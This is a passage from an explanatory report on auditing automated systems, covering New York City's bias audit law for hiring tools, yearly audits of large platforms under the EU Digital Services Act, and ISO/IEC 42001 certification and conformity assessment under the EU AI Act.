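To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds for each ratio. Take the tool that selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and add 100 applicants of unknown sex. The method assigns all the unknown applicants to the group in question. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* unknown applicants, the group's selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). For the women:

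- If the tool selected none of the unknown applicants, the rate is 45 ÷ 200, or 22.5%, and the ratio is 0.225 ÷ 0.50 = 0.45.
- If the tool selected all of them, the rate is 145 ÷ 200, or 72.5%, and the ratio is 0.725 ÷ 0.50 = 1.45.

At the upper bound, women would be the most selected group, so under the law's definition their ratio would be 1 and the men's 0.69.

The bounds assume that every unknown applicant is a woman and that the men's rate stays at 50%. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is unlikely to hold. Without the second, the ratio could fall slightly below 0.45. If the unknown applicants were 75 women whom the tool rejected and 25 men whom it selected, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 175 and the men's 75 ÷ 125, a ratio of 0.43.

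Among the published ratios the researchers could do this calculation for, 70% had a lower bound below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. Both percentages measure how often missing information could turn an apparently acceptable ratio into a low one, and they depend heavily on what is assumed about the unknown applicants. They don't estimate how many tools disadvantage a group.

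Auditors could reduce this uncertainty with records they may already have, because the tool also assessed the applicants whose details are missing. If an auditor reported that the tool had selected 48 of these 100 applicants, a reader could rule out both extremes. Even if all 100 were women, the overall rate for women would be 93 ÷ 200 and their ratio 0.93. A very uneven mix could still hide a large gap, for example if all 48 selected applicants were men and all 52 rejected ones were women. The law requires auditors to report the number of unknown applicants but not how many of them the tool selected.

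Pooling employers' records can hide a disparity at one of them, even when every record is complete. If one employer selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.5. If the other employers in the pool select 1,960 of 4,900 men and 1,960 of 4,900 women, the pool as a whole has selected 2,000 of 5,000 men and 1,980 of 5,000 women, a ratio of 0.99. The first employer may publish 0.99 as its own bias audit result because it contributed its records to the pool.

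Readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that several employers, including JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, had posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue with what appeared to be the same results. Shared data is a plausible and lawful explanation, but an applicant to one of these companies could easily mistake the figures for that company's own record.

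Test data can make an audit meaningless. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Roughly half of any large group will get a random score above the median, so the ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. In another case, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. Only 16% of the reports used test data, while 75% used historical data and the researchers could not identify the type in the remaining 9%. But the rules require the auditor only to explain how it obtained the test data, so an invented sample can satisfy them.

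### Employers that publish nothing

Most employers in the city have not published an audit that researchers could find. About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 employers (5%) and notices for 13 (3%). Gerchick and colleagues, who searched for longer, found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may not be covered by the law, so the gap does not show how many companies broke it.

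Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot conclude that the employer has broken the law without knowing whether the law applies. The employer may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool has too little influence on its decisions to be covered. It may have emailed its notices or posted its audit on an obscure page. It may also be unaware of the law, be waiting for an auditor, or have commissioned an audit and withheld the results. Researchers can therefore report how many employers visibly comply but not how many fail to.

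Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. DCWP can seek penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with a low impact ratio might therefore risk a fine rather than publish evidence that an applicant's lawyer could use. If employers reason this way, those with the worst results are the least likely to publish, and the published audits make hiring tools in the city look fairer than they are.

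Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked under New York City's bias audit law. According to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors had serious difficulty getting the data they needed and worried that the law's loose wording would let employers pick favourable data or comply only with the letter of the law. Groves and colleagues also found that industry lobbying had influenced the definition of a covered tool. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common cherry-picking is, but they identify a problem that outsiders could not see in the published audit summaries.

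### How the city enforced the law

In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner told a City Council committee that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources to make up for that lack of expertise (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The commissioner described an "education-first approach" and said the department had received few complaints.

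In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and carried out the audits whose results were apparently duplicated.

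The 17 findings are only potential violations, but two reviewers applying the same rules to the same companies should not differ so widely. The state auditors attributed the difference to DCWP's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. Both reviews covered only companies that had already published an audit, so neither can be used to estimate how many employers failed to publish a required one.

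For those employers, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) depended mainly on complaints, and the complaint system barely worked. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP received only two complaints about these tools. Applicants also have little basis for a complaint without information from the employer. In its guidance, DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but the employer's notice does not have to include the name, and an employer that breaks the law may send no notice.

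The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement, which DCWP rarely used. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no proactive powers of investigation, but the auditors' reading seems more convincing because DCWP was able to review 32 companies that researchers had identified.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. But it had received so few complaints, and missed so many of the potential violations in its own sample, that it was not in a good position to know how common non-compliance was. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, use of the technology office's expertise, and monitoring of whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare,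 to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 of the Comptroller's findings, although it might look into some.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, along with more money and staff and a new division for research and analytics, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm expects tougher enforcement in general and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. These changes show greater capacity, but they are not evidence that the department has begun to examine bias audits more closely.

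A City Council bill reported in May 2026 would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP, with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. The Council's *Local Law No. 25*, passed in 2026, orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, August 2026) describes the core duties as an annual independent audit, a published summary and notice to candidates.

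### The case for keeping the audits

Defenders of the law can point out that almost everything critics know about these audits comes from documents the law required employers to publish. Before 2023, outsiders had no comparable public figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. Gerchick and colleagues have combined the results of 116 audits into an open dataset. The Comptroller's staff could test DCWP's work because researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had identified companies with published audits. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but credit it with increasing public information and creating a market for auditors.

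This is a good argument for compulsory publication, and it rests partly on the calculation being simple. A more thorough audit would be harder to standardise, and employers could dispute its method as well as its result. Even a crude ratio of 0.33 gives an applicant, a journalist or the Commission on Human Rights something specific to ask about.

The published figures are less comparable than their common format suggests. Two employers can each report an impact ratio of 0.9 even if one used its own complete records and the other used a pool in which most applicants' details are missing. Comparing audits over time is also difficult. Of 25 reports from 2023, researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13. Some employers or auditors had overwritten the earlier audit with the new one at the same web address, and few reports contained enough detail to show whether the tool had changed.

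Several of these problems have fairly simple remedies. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file each audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, that the agency keep every version in a public repository, and that each audit identify the tool's version and the period the data cover. They also want auditors to publish uncertainty bounds and results for applicants whose details are unknown. These changes would improve the figures and make missing audits easier to spot. The agency would still have to find out which employers use a covered tool, and someone would still have to decide how low a ratio may fall before an employer must act.

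Other states have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, so its rule covers outcomes rather than the publication of a ratio. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no bias audit. Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing as evidence in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to test their tools even though they do not have to publish the results.

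## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online services, requires each of the largest online platforms to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Unlike New York's bias auditors, who publish ratios and leave others to judge them, this auditor must state whether the platform complies with each of its duties under the Act.

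The requirement covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and enforces the Act against them. The designated services include social networks, online shops, pornography sites and Wikipedia. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

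### From risk assessment to the Commission

The audit is one link in a yearly chain, which Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, trace through the legal texts:

1. The platform assesses its own "systemic risks" under Article 34. These are the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to health, well-being and people at risk of gender-based violence. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds.
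2. The auditor tests whether the platform has met these two duties and the Act's many others, such as those on complaints and advertising.
3. The auditor gives an opinion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Any opinion short of positive must come with recommendations.
4. The platform responds to the recommendations in an audit implementation report.
5. The Commission receives the reports, and the platform publishes a version without the confidential parts. The Commission may draw on an audit, but it needs its own legal findings before it can fine anyone.

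In 2024 the Commission issued detailed rules for auditors in a Delegated Regulation. It requires a reasonable level of assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use. Auditors must explain their methods and justify the size and selection of their samples, to limit the risk of missing a failure. The regulation defines tests broadly, as "measurements, experiments or other checks, including checks of algorithmic systems", but requires them only where the auditor still has "reasonable doubts" after analysing the other evidence.

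The auditors in the first round also followed ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard. It allows them to read documents and code, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview managers, ask third parties for confirmation, or repeat a procedure themselves. They can examine either a platform's controls or the results. To find out whether users receive notices on time, for example, an auditor could check that the software alerts staff to late notices, or compare the dates on a sample of notices.

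### One duty in two audit reports

Recommender systems are software that chooses which posts or videos each user sees. Article 27 requires platforms to disclose their systems' main parameters in plain language and let users switch between the options on offer. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. *Beyond the Checkbox* compares how auditors tested these duties in the 2024 reports.

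To audit YouTube, the accountancy firm EY changed the recommendation settings, compared the outputs before and after, and concluded that the user's choices influence the main parameters. In its work on YouTube's risk assessment, EY also read documentation and code for the recommender and found that the main parameters matched those YouTube publishes. This is a better check than readers of a public register can make, because EY compared a published statement with the system behind it.

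EY did not report how much changing the setting affects recommendations, so a user cannot tell from the opinion whether the control is worth using. The setting would have an influence whether changing it replaced two of the next 50 recommended videos or 45.

For TikTok, KPMG asked the harder question of whether the options worked properly throughout the audit period. It reported that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender. According to *Beyond the Checkbox*, TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted limits of this kind, while other platforms received positive ones despite comparable difficulties. The difference between the YouTube and TikTok reports could come entirely from the questions the auditors asked, so it does not show that YouTube gives its users more control than TikTok does.

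Even the same firm did not always use the same test. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the option to change the recommender was available and easy to reach, which tests the interface rather than the recommendations.

Meta, Facebook's owner, largely set the benchmark for EY's audit of Facebook. Holznagel found in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY's criteria repeated the wording of the Act and added "management's definition" of a term where Meta had supplied one. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook's option without profiling was "non-sticky", meaning that the choice did not last. EY's report did not mention the problem, and a test against its criteria would not have caught it because they did not require the choice to last.

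### Results of three rounds

The 2024 round covered 19 services, and every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Gjorgjiev (2026). For 2025, the most detailed count is KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in them appearing useful. KPMG read 23 reports; two more services, Temu and XNXX, had not published theirs by December 2025. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat's was positive and Snapchat's was positive with comments, while the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion on either.

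An overall negative opinion can result from failing only a few duties. In 2025, 79% of the opinions on individual duties were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative. At that rate, a service with 80 audited duties would fail about five.

In 2024 the shares were 72%, 17% and 11%, and KPMG describes the change since then as a steady improvement. Some of the change may be real, but the shares leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, and four of the services in the 2025 figures were new. The counting method also affects the results for individual services. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions in 2024 to the highest share of them in 2025. Its auditor gave one opinion per article of the Act, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty within the article, so a single negative opinion could count several times.

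The 2025 results differ greatly between duties:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the recommender's main parameters (Article 27) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a recommender option without profiling (Article 38) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
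| Tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge it (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors can establish from the records whether a platform sent a notice on time and with the right information. It is much harder to judge whether a platform has adequately reduced the risk to an election, and auditors who doubted it mostly added comments. The results therefore don't show that platforms handle risks to democracy better than they handle notices. Article 16(5) is also one of the duties closest to the people affected, so the audits' finding that many platforms fail to tell people properly what they have decided is useful. However, it concerns only the notices, which can meet the requirements even when the decision is wrong.

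In 2024, between 13% and 25% of audit opinions on the various parts of Article 27, which covers recommender systems, were negative. A year later none were, but auditors still commented that many platforms say too little about how they weight the parameters. For example, a platform may tell users that watch time and likes both matter, but not that one counts ten times as much as the other.

At the start of December 2026, some documents from the third round had yet to appear, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, so there are no complete counts. This round also covers the platforms' commitments under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

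### Who decides what the law means

The Act uses many words, such as "promptly" and "frequently", without defining them. Facebook told its auditor that a user "frequently" posts clearly illegal content after seven violations in a year, which leads to a 24-hour geo-block. For decisions on complaints, it interpreted "without undue delay" as 72 hours. Holznagel considers the first benchmark surprisingly lenient. The public knows about these benchmarks only because the audit report had to disclose them, which is one of the clearer benefits of the system.

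EY did not say whether it agreed with Facebook's definitions. Its contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation and left ambiguous terms for Meta to define. The auditors have a reasonable case for this. Their professional standard bars them from judging a subject against vague criteria, and the law's criteria are vague. Neither the Act nor the Delegated Regulation sets an evidence threshold for compliance. The regulation also requires auditors to define their criteria using information from the platform, including the platform's own benchmarks. It would also be odd for an accountancy firm to decide, in a report its client paid for, how many illegal posts a person may publish before losing access.

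Holznagel replies that Article 37 requires auditors to assess whether a platform complies with the Act, and that an auditor who adopts the platform's definitions can only assess whether the platform complies with its own reading of the Act. On this view, auditors should publish their interpretations and accept that they will sometimes disagree, as lower courts do. This seems the better reading of Article 37. Audit results would still not be comparable, because one auditor might read "frequently" as three violations and another as ten, and only the Commission or the courts can set a common standard.

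In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which, in KPMG's summary, treat a user's own statement of age as insufficient. A year earlier, in its audit of Meta's compliance with the ban on profiling-based advertising to minors, EY had accepted the user's stated age as the measure of "reasonable certainty" that someone was a child. In the 2026 reports, most companies compare their child protection measures with the guidelines. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

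### Duties under investigation

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. Both lists included duties to protect minors, assess and reduce systemic risks, and give researchers access to data. The Commission was investigating the platforms over these duties, and EY wrote that the investigations might turn up significant contrary evidence. The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO belong, advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert suggests that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

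Auditors have some reason for caution when they know an investigator may hold contrary evidence, but they never see all the evidence and can limit a conclusion to what they examined. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits them to skip a duty, and points out that EY said Meta had cooperated fully and imposed no limits on EY's work. The Commission has not formally ruled on the practice.

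As a result, auditors say least about the subjects that most concern the regulator. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information from the Commission under the Act. Systemic risk was the most common subject, followed by recommender systems. AliExpress's auditor was among those that withheld opinions on systemic risk in 2024. In 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in a case about the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

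### How auditors tested systemic risk

The auditors who gave an opinion on systemic risk mostly examined the platform's paperwork. EY inspected YouTube's scores for the likelihood and severity of each risk, along with the thresholds and the reasons behind them. Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned the scores or made any estimate of its own. The Act also requires platforms to do a new risk assessment before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. In at least three audits, the auditor recommended clearer policies on when to do one, but Albert observes that none of these recommendations settled whether the platform should already have done one for a particular launch.

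Under this approach, the audit depends on the quality of the platform's own risk assessment. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law studied three years of these assessments and found them unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability, according to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

EY's report on YouTube also states that the firm gives no opinion, "nor any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. The KPMG and Deloitte reports contain similar statements. EY explains that algorithms may not work consistently or as intended. Holznagel answers that this is a reason to test them, and that evidence about recommender systems from whistleblowers, journalists and researchers was already enough to raise the "reasonable doubts" that make testing compulsory.

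Auditors did little testing, even of simple duties. The Act requires platforms to confirm receipt when someone reports illegal content. EY's published procedure for Facebook describes inspecting "a submission" and finding that a receipt had gone out. If the system failed to send a receipt for one report in 20, checking one random report would miss the fault 95% of the time, while checking a random sample of 100 would miss it less than 1% of the time (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006). Holznagel notes that under an earlier German law, evaluators sent platforms a substantial number of reports and observed the response.

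### Comparing the audits with direct tests

*Beyond the Checkbox* covers four audit reports from the 2024 round, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The researchers recorded how the auditors tested compliance with three sets of duties: user control over recommenders, the ban on profiling minors for advertising, and the ban on targeting advertisements with sensitive data such as health or political opinions.

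The auditors used different methods to check how platforms handle sensitive data in advertising. EY confirmed that YouTube does not offer advertisers sensitive categories to choose from. For Meta, it relied on a contract that made the advertiser responsible for the data. KPMG checked that TikTok blocks advertisements containing forbidden keywords. None of these methods would detect an advertiser that used harmless-looking interests to reach people with a particular illness. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more testing.

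They recommend adding tests in which simulated users spend days or weeks on a platform while software records what it shows them. Such tests show what the recommender does, and researchers can run them without the platform's consent. They cover much less of the law than an audit, which can also examine staffing, governance and complaints. They are also hard to repeat, and simulated users behave less naturally than people. One earlier test of this kind found that, for certain accounts, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of its recommendations, although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who read only TikTok's description of its explanations would have had little reason to suspect this.

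The study ran no such test, but researchers from the same Slovak institute did in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026). They created three pairs of TikTok accounts, each with one minor and one adult who shared the same interests, gender and location. Over ten days they collected 7,095 videos, and an AI model classified 1,346 of them as some form of advertising. The model also judged whether each video's topic matched the user's interests.

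The minors saw few formal advertisements, the kind that advertisers pay TikTok to show, and the researchers found no sign that TikTok had matched these to the minors' interests. Other commercial videos, such as those in which a brand pays an influencer, did match their interests. The match was five to eight times stronger than for formal advertisements shown to adults, and strongest for videos with no advertising label. Three pairs of accounts are too few to estimate precisely what happens to teenagers across the EU.

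The result is consistent with the audits because the Act counts content as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to show it. TikTok could therefore comply with the ban while its recommender targeted children with influencer marketing. A positive audit opinion on this duty could be correct but give parents little information about what their children see. Better testing revealed this gap, but closing it would require a change in the law.

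### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 is meant to give outsiders better evidence than simulated accounts. It lets vetted researchers request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, and requires platforms to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public. A second Delegated Regulation, in force since 29 October 2025, standardises how platforms handle requests, provides for secure environments for analysing sensitive data, and makes it easier to find out what data a platform holds.

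No platform received a negative opinion on Article 40, which covers researchers' access to data, in the 2025 round, but this is weak evidence that access works. KPMG reports that platforms had policies and intake procedures but received no requests during the audit period. Auditors could therefore confirm that the procedures existed but not that a researcher would get the data. About half of the services treated the provisions on vetted access as not yet applicable. On access to public data, auditors reached no conclusion for 24% of services because of open investigations. Auditors must take the new rules into account for the first time in the 2026 reports.

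### The case of X

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, but X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to issue negative opinions on systemic-risk duties. It gave its opinions on these duties even though the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over systemic risk.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the data risks but did not produce it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but limits how widely they spread. X counted this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI criticised X for not considering whether leaving the posts online also created a risk. FTI did not establish how often X's recommender spread harmful posts.

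X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. In its implementation report, it cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It hired BDO for the second round. BDO's report (X, 2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 and includes an appendix describing the tests and their results. BDO followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

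According to KPMG, all of BDO's opinions on individual duties were positive or positive with comments, although its overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations. BDO thus repeated none of FTI's negative opinions on individual duties, even though no auditor had found that X had corrected the faults. Albert infers that X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold judgement. The sequence of events fits this explanation but does not prove it. The Act lets platforms change auditors, AliExpress did so in the same year, and some other EU laws require companies to rotate auditors to protect independence.

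On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. The fine was for breaches of transparency duties, including faults in X's public archive of advertisements, which lacked essential data and was hard to access. The decision did not cover systemic risk, the subject of FTI's most serious findings. The first audit cannot have prompted the case, because the Commission opened proceedings before the audit period was half over.

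In response to the fine, X drew up a plan for complying with the rules, which the Commission approved in July 2026, as reported in MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Elon Musk is trying to have the fine overturned, and the US government says it will join the effort, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

X is also under investigation over the risk that its chatbot, Grok, generated sexual images of people without their consent. In its 2026 risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI features make such images easier to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that it mostly discussed them as material made elsewhere. An auditor could question that omission, but one who follows the industry group's advice may give no opinion while the investigation is open. The European Commission could settle whether auditors may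 withhold an opinion during an investigation when it evaluates the Act. It has begun collecting evidence for that evaluation (*Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*).

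## Certificates and conformity assessments: checking the process instead of the decisions

When auditors checked how online platforms handle systemic risk, they mostly examined the platforms' own risk assessments. Certifiers of AI management work this way by design. In this approach, called process assurance, the auditor checks that an organisation has suitable procedures and follows them, then infers that its systems are sound. The auditor collects evidence about the procedures but largely assumes that good procedures produce sound systems. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that their own method relies on the "widely accepted premise" that governance shapes how systems behave, and that testing this premise would take long studies across many fields.

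### How an organisation gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which ISO/IEC (2025) define as the connected elements an organisation uses to set policies and objectives for AI, together with the processes for achieving them. For a company that sells a hiring tool, the system might consist of a policy on bias, a manager responsible for it, a test before each release and a yearly meeting where directors review the results.

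The organisation first proposes a scope, which may cover only the team behind one product. An outside certifier then carries out a two-stage audit.

In stage 1 the auditor mainly reads documents. According to the consultancy Elevate Consult, these include the AI policy, the risk assessment method, the impact assessments, records of internal audits and management reviews, and the Statement of Applicability, in which the organisation lists the standard's controls and explains which it has adopted. This stage takes one or two days. According to its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, the certifier LRQA also discusses the system with senior management and evaluates how the client deals with the risks it has found.

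Stage 2 checks whether the procedures work in practice, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains. An auditor might pick a past release of the hiring tool, ask for its bias test and ask a developer what would have happened if the tool had failed it. An organisation that passes both stages receives a three-year certificate and must have a surveillance audit every year to keep it. Some companies must be certified, and the Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* gives the example of Microsoft suppliers with high-risk uses of AI.

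The certificate names the organisation, the scope, the standard and the period of validity. It gives no error rate or impact ratio, and the standard sets no limit for either. The organisation chooses its own objectives and decides which risks to accept. One vendor may block any release with an impact ratio below 0.9, while another accepts 0.7 and records its reasons. Both can hold the same certificate, so a job applicant who sees it on their websites cannot tell from it which vendor applies the stricter limit.

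### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds rules on AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers, can assess them against the new standard. ISO (2025) presents it as a way to make these audits consistent and credible.

Much of the final draft of ISO/IEC (2025) concerned conflicts of interest. It barred certifiers from advising their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers also could not perform a client's internal audits, or get round the ban by calling the work an "inspection" or "assessment". They could still teach public courses if they kept to generic material.

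The draft also required certifiers to define what their staff must know about AI, the relevant law and the client's line of business. Because one person rarely knows all of this, a team could meet the requirements together. Such a team is an improvement on a general management auditor who has never seen a model tested, but these knowledge requirements don't oblige it to test the client's models.

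Certifiers also needed insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. According to a note in the draft, this covers damage that arises when a client breaches its organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability. An applicant whom a certified company's tool wrongly rejected would therefore have to show that the company had breached those obligations, as well as that the decision was wrong.

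According to Elevate Consult, the length of an audit depends on the number of employees in scope, the number and complexity of AI systems, the complexity of operations and the number of sites. The list doesn't include how many people the systems assess, so a ten-person company whose one tool screens two million applicants could get a relatively short audit.

ISO/IEC 42006 also allows a certifier of AI products to use a management-system certificate "to avoid double tests". But the certificate is evidence about how a company works, so the product certifier would still have to examine the product.

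### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

A conformity assessment is a check that a product meets legal requirements. The EU's AI Act requires one before a provider, usually the company that developed the system, puts a high-risk AI system on the market. The type of system determines whether the provider needs a notified body, an outside organisation that national authorities have approved to do such checks. The rules are in the European Commission's *Article 43*, and the amendments are in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text.

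| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, education, credit, public benefits, critical infrastructure, policing, migration or courts | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority if the user is a police, immigration or asylum service or an EU body | 2 December 2027 |
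| AI in products such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

The maker of a hiring tool assesses itself, even if it follows no recognised standard. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to check that its quality management system complies with the Act, that the AI system meets the requirements according to its technical documentation, and that its development process and later monitoring match that documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality system and the documentation, then keeps the quality system under surveillance.

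The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other self-assessed fields. It must first consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

The technical documentation covers much more about the system than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, it must describe:

- the system's purpose, version, general logic and what it optimises for
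- the training data, where they came from and how staff labelled and cleaned them
- the tests, including measures of accuracy and of potentially discriminatory impacts, with signed and dated reports
- the accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used
- the foreseeable risks, the human oversight and the plan for monitoring the system after sale

A provider of hiring tools that followed this list honestly would have to look for discrimination. But the list doesn't set a limit on how much discrimination is acceptable, and the provider explains why its chosen measures are appropriate. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form. The public does not see the file, but national authorities can ask for it, and bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation through those authorities. The Act's separate duties on logging and explanation matter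 more to someone who disputes a single decision.

Providers must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, are supposed to make these duties more precise. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were due to adopt them by April 2025, but the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to slides from the Council of the EU. To save time, the two bodies decided that a draft with enough support at public enquiry could skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains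 that comments from the enquiry would then be held over for the next version.

The bodies adopted the first standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a published standard creates the presumption only after the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission listed EN 18286 in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

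So the first official standard under the Act, EN 18286, covers the provider's procedures, specifically the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy and data quality, need separate standards. Until those exist, makers of biometric systems cannot choose self-assessment. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot substitute for them, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

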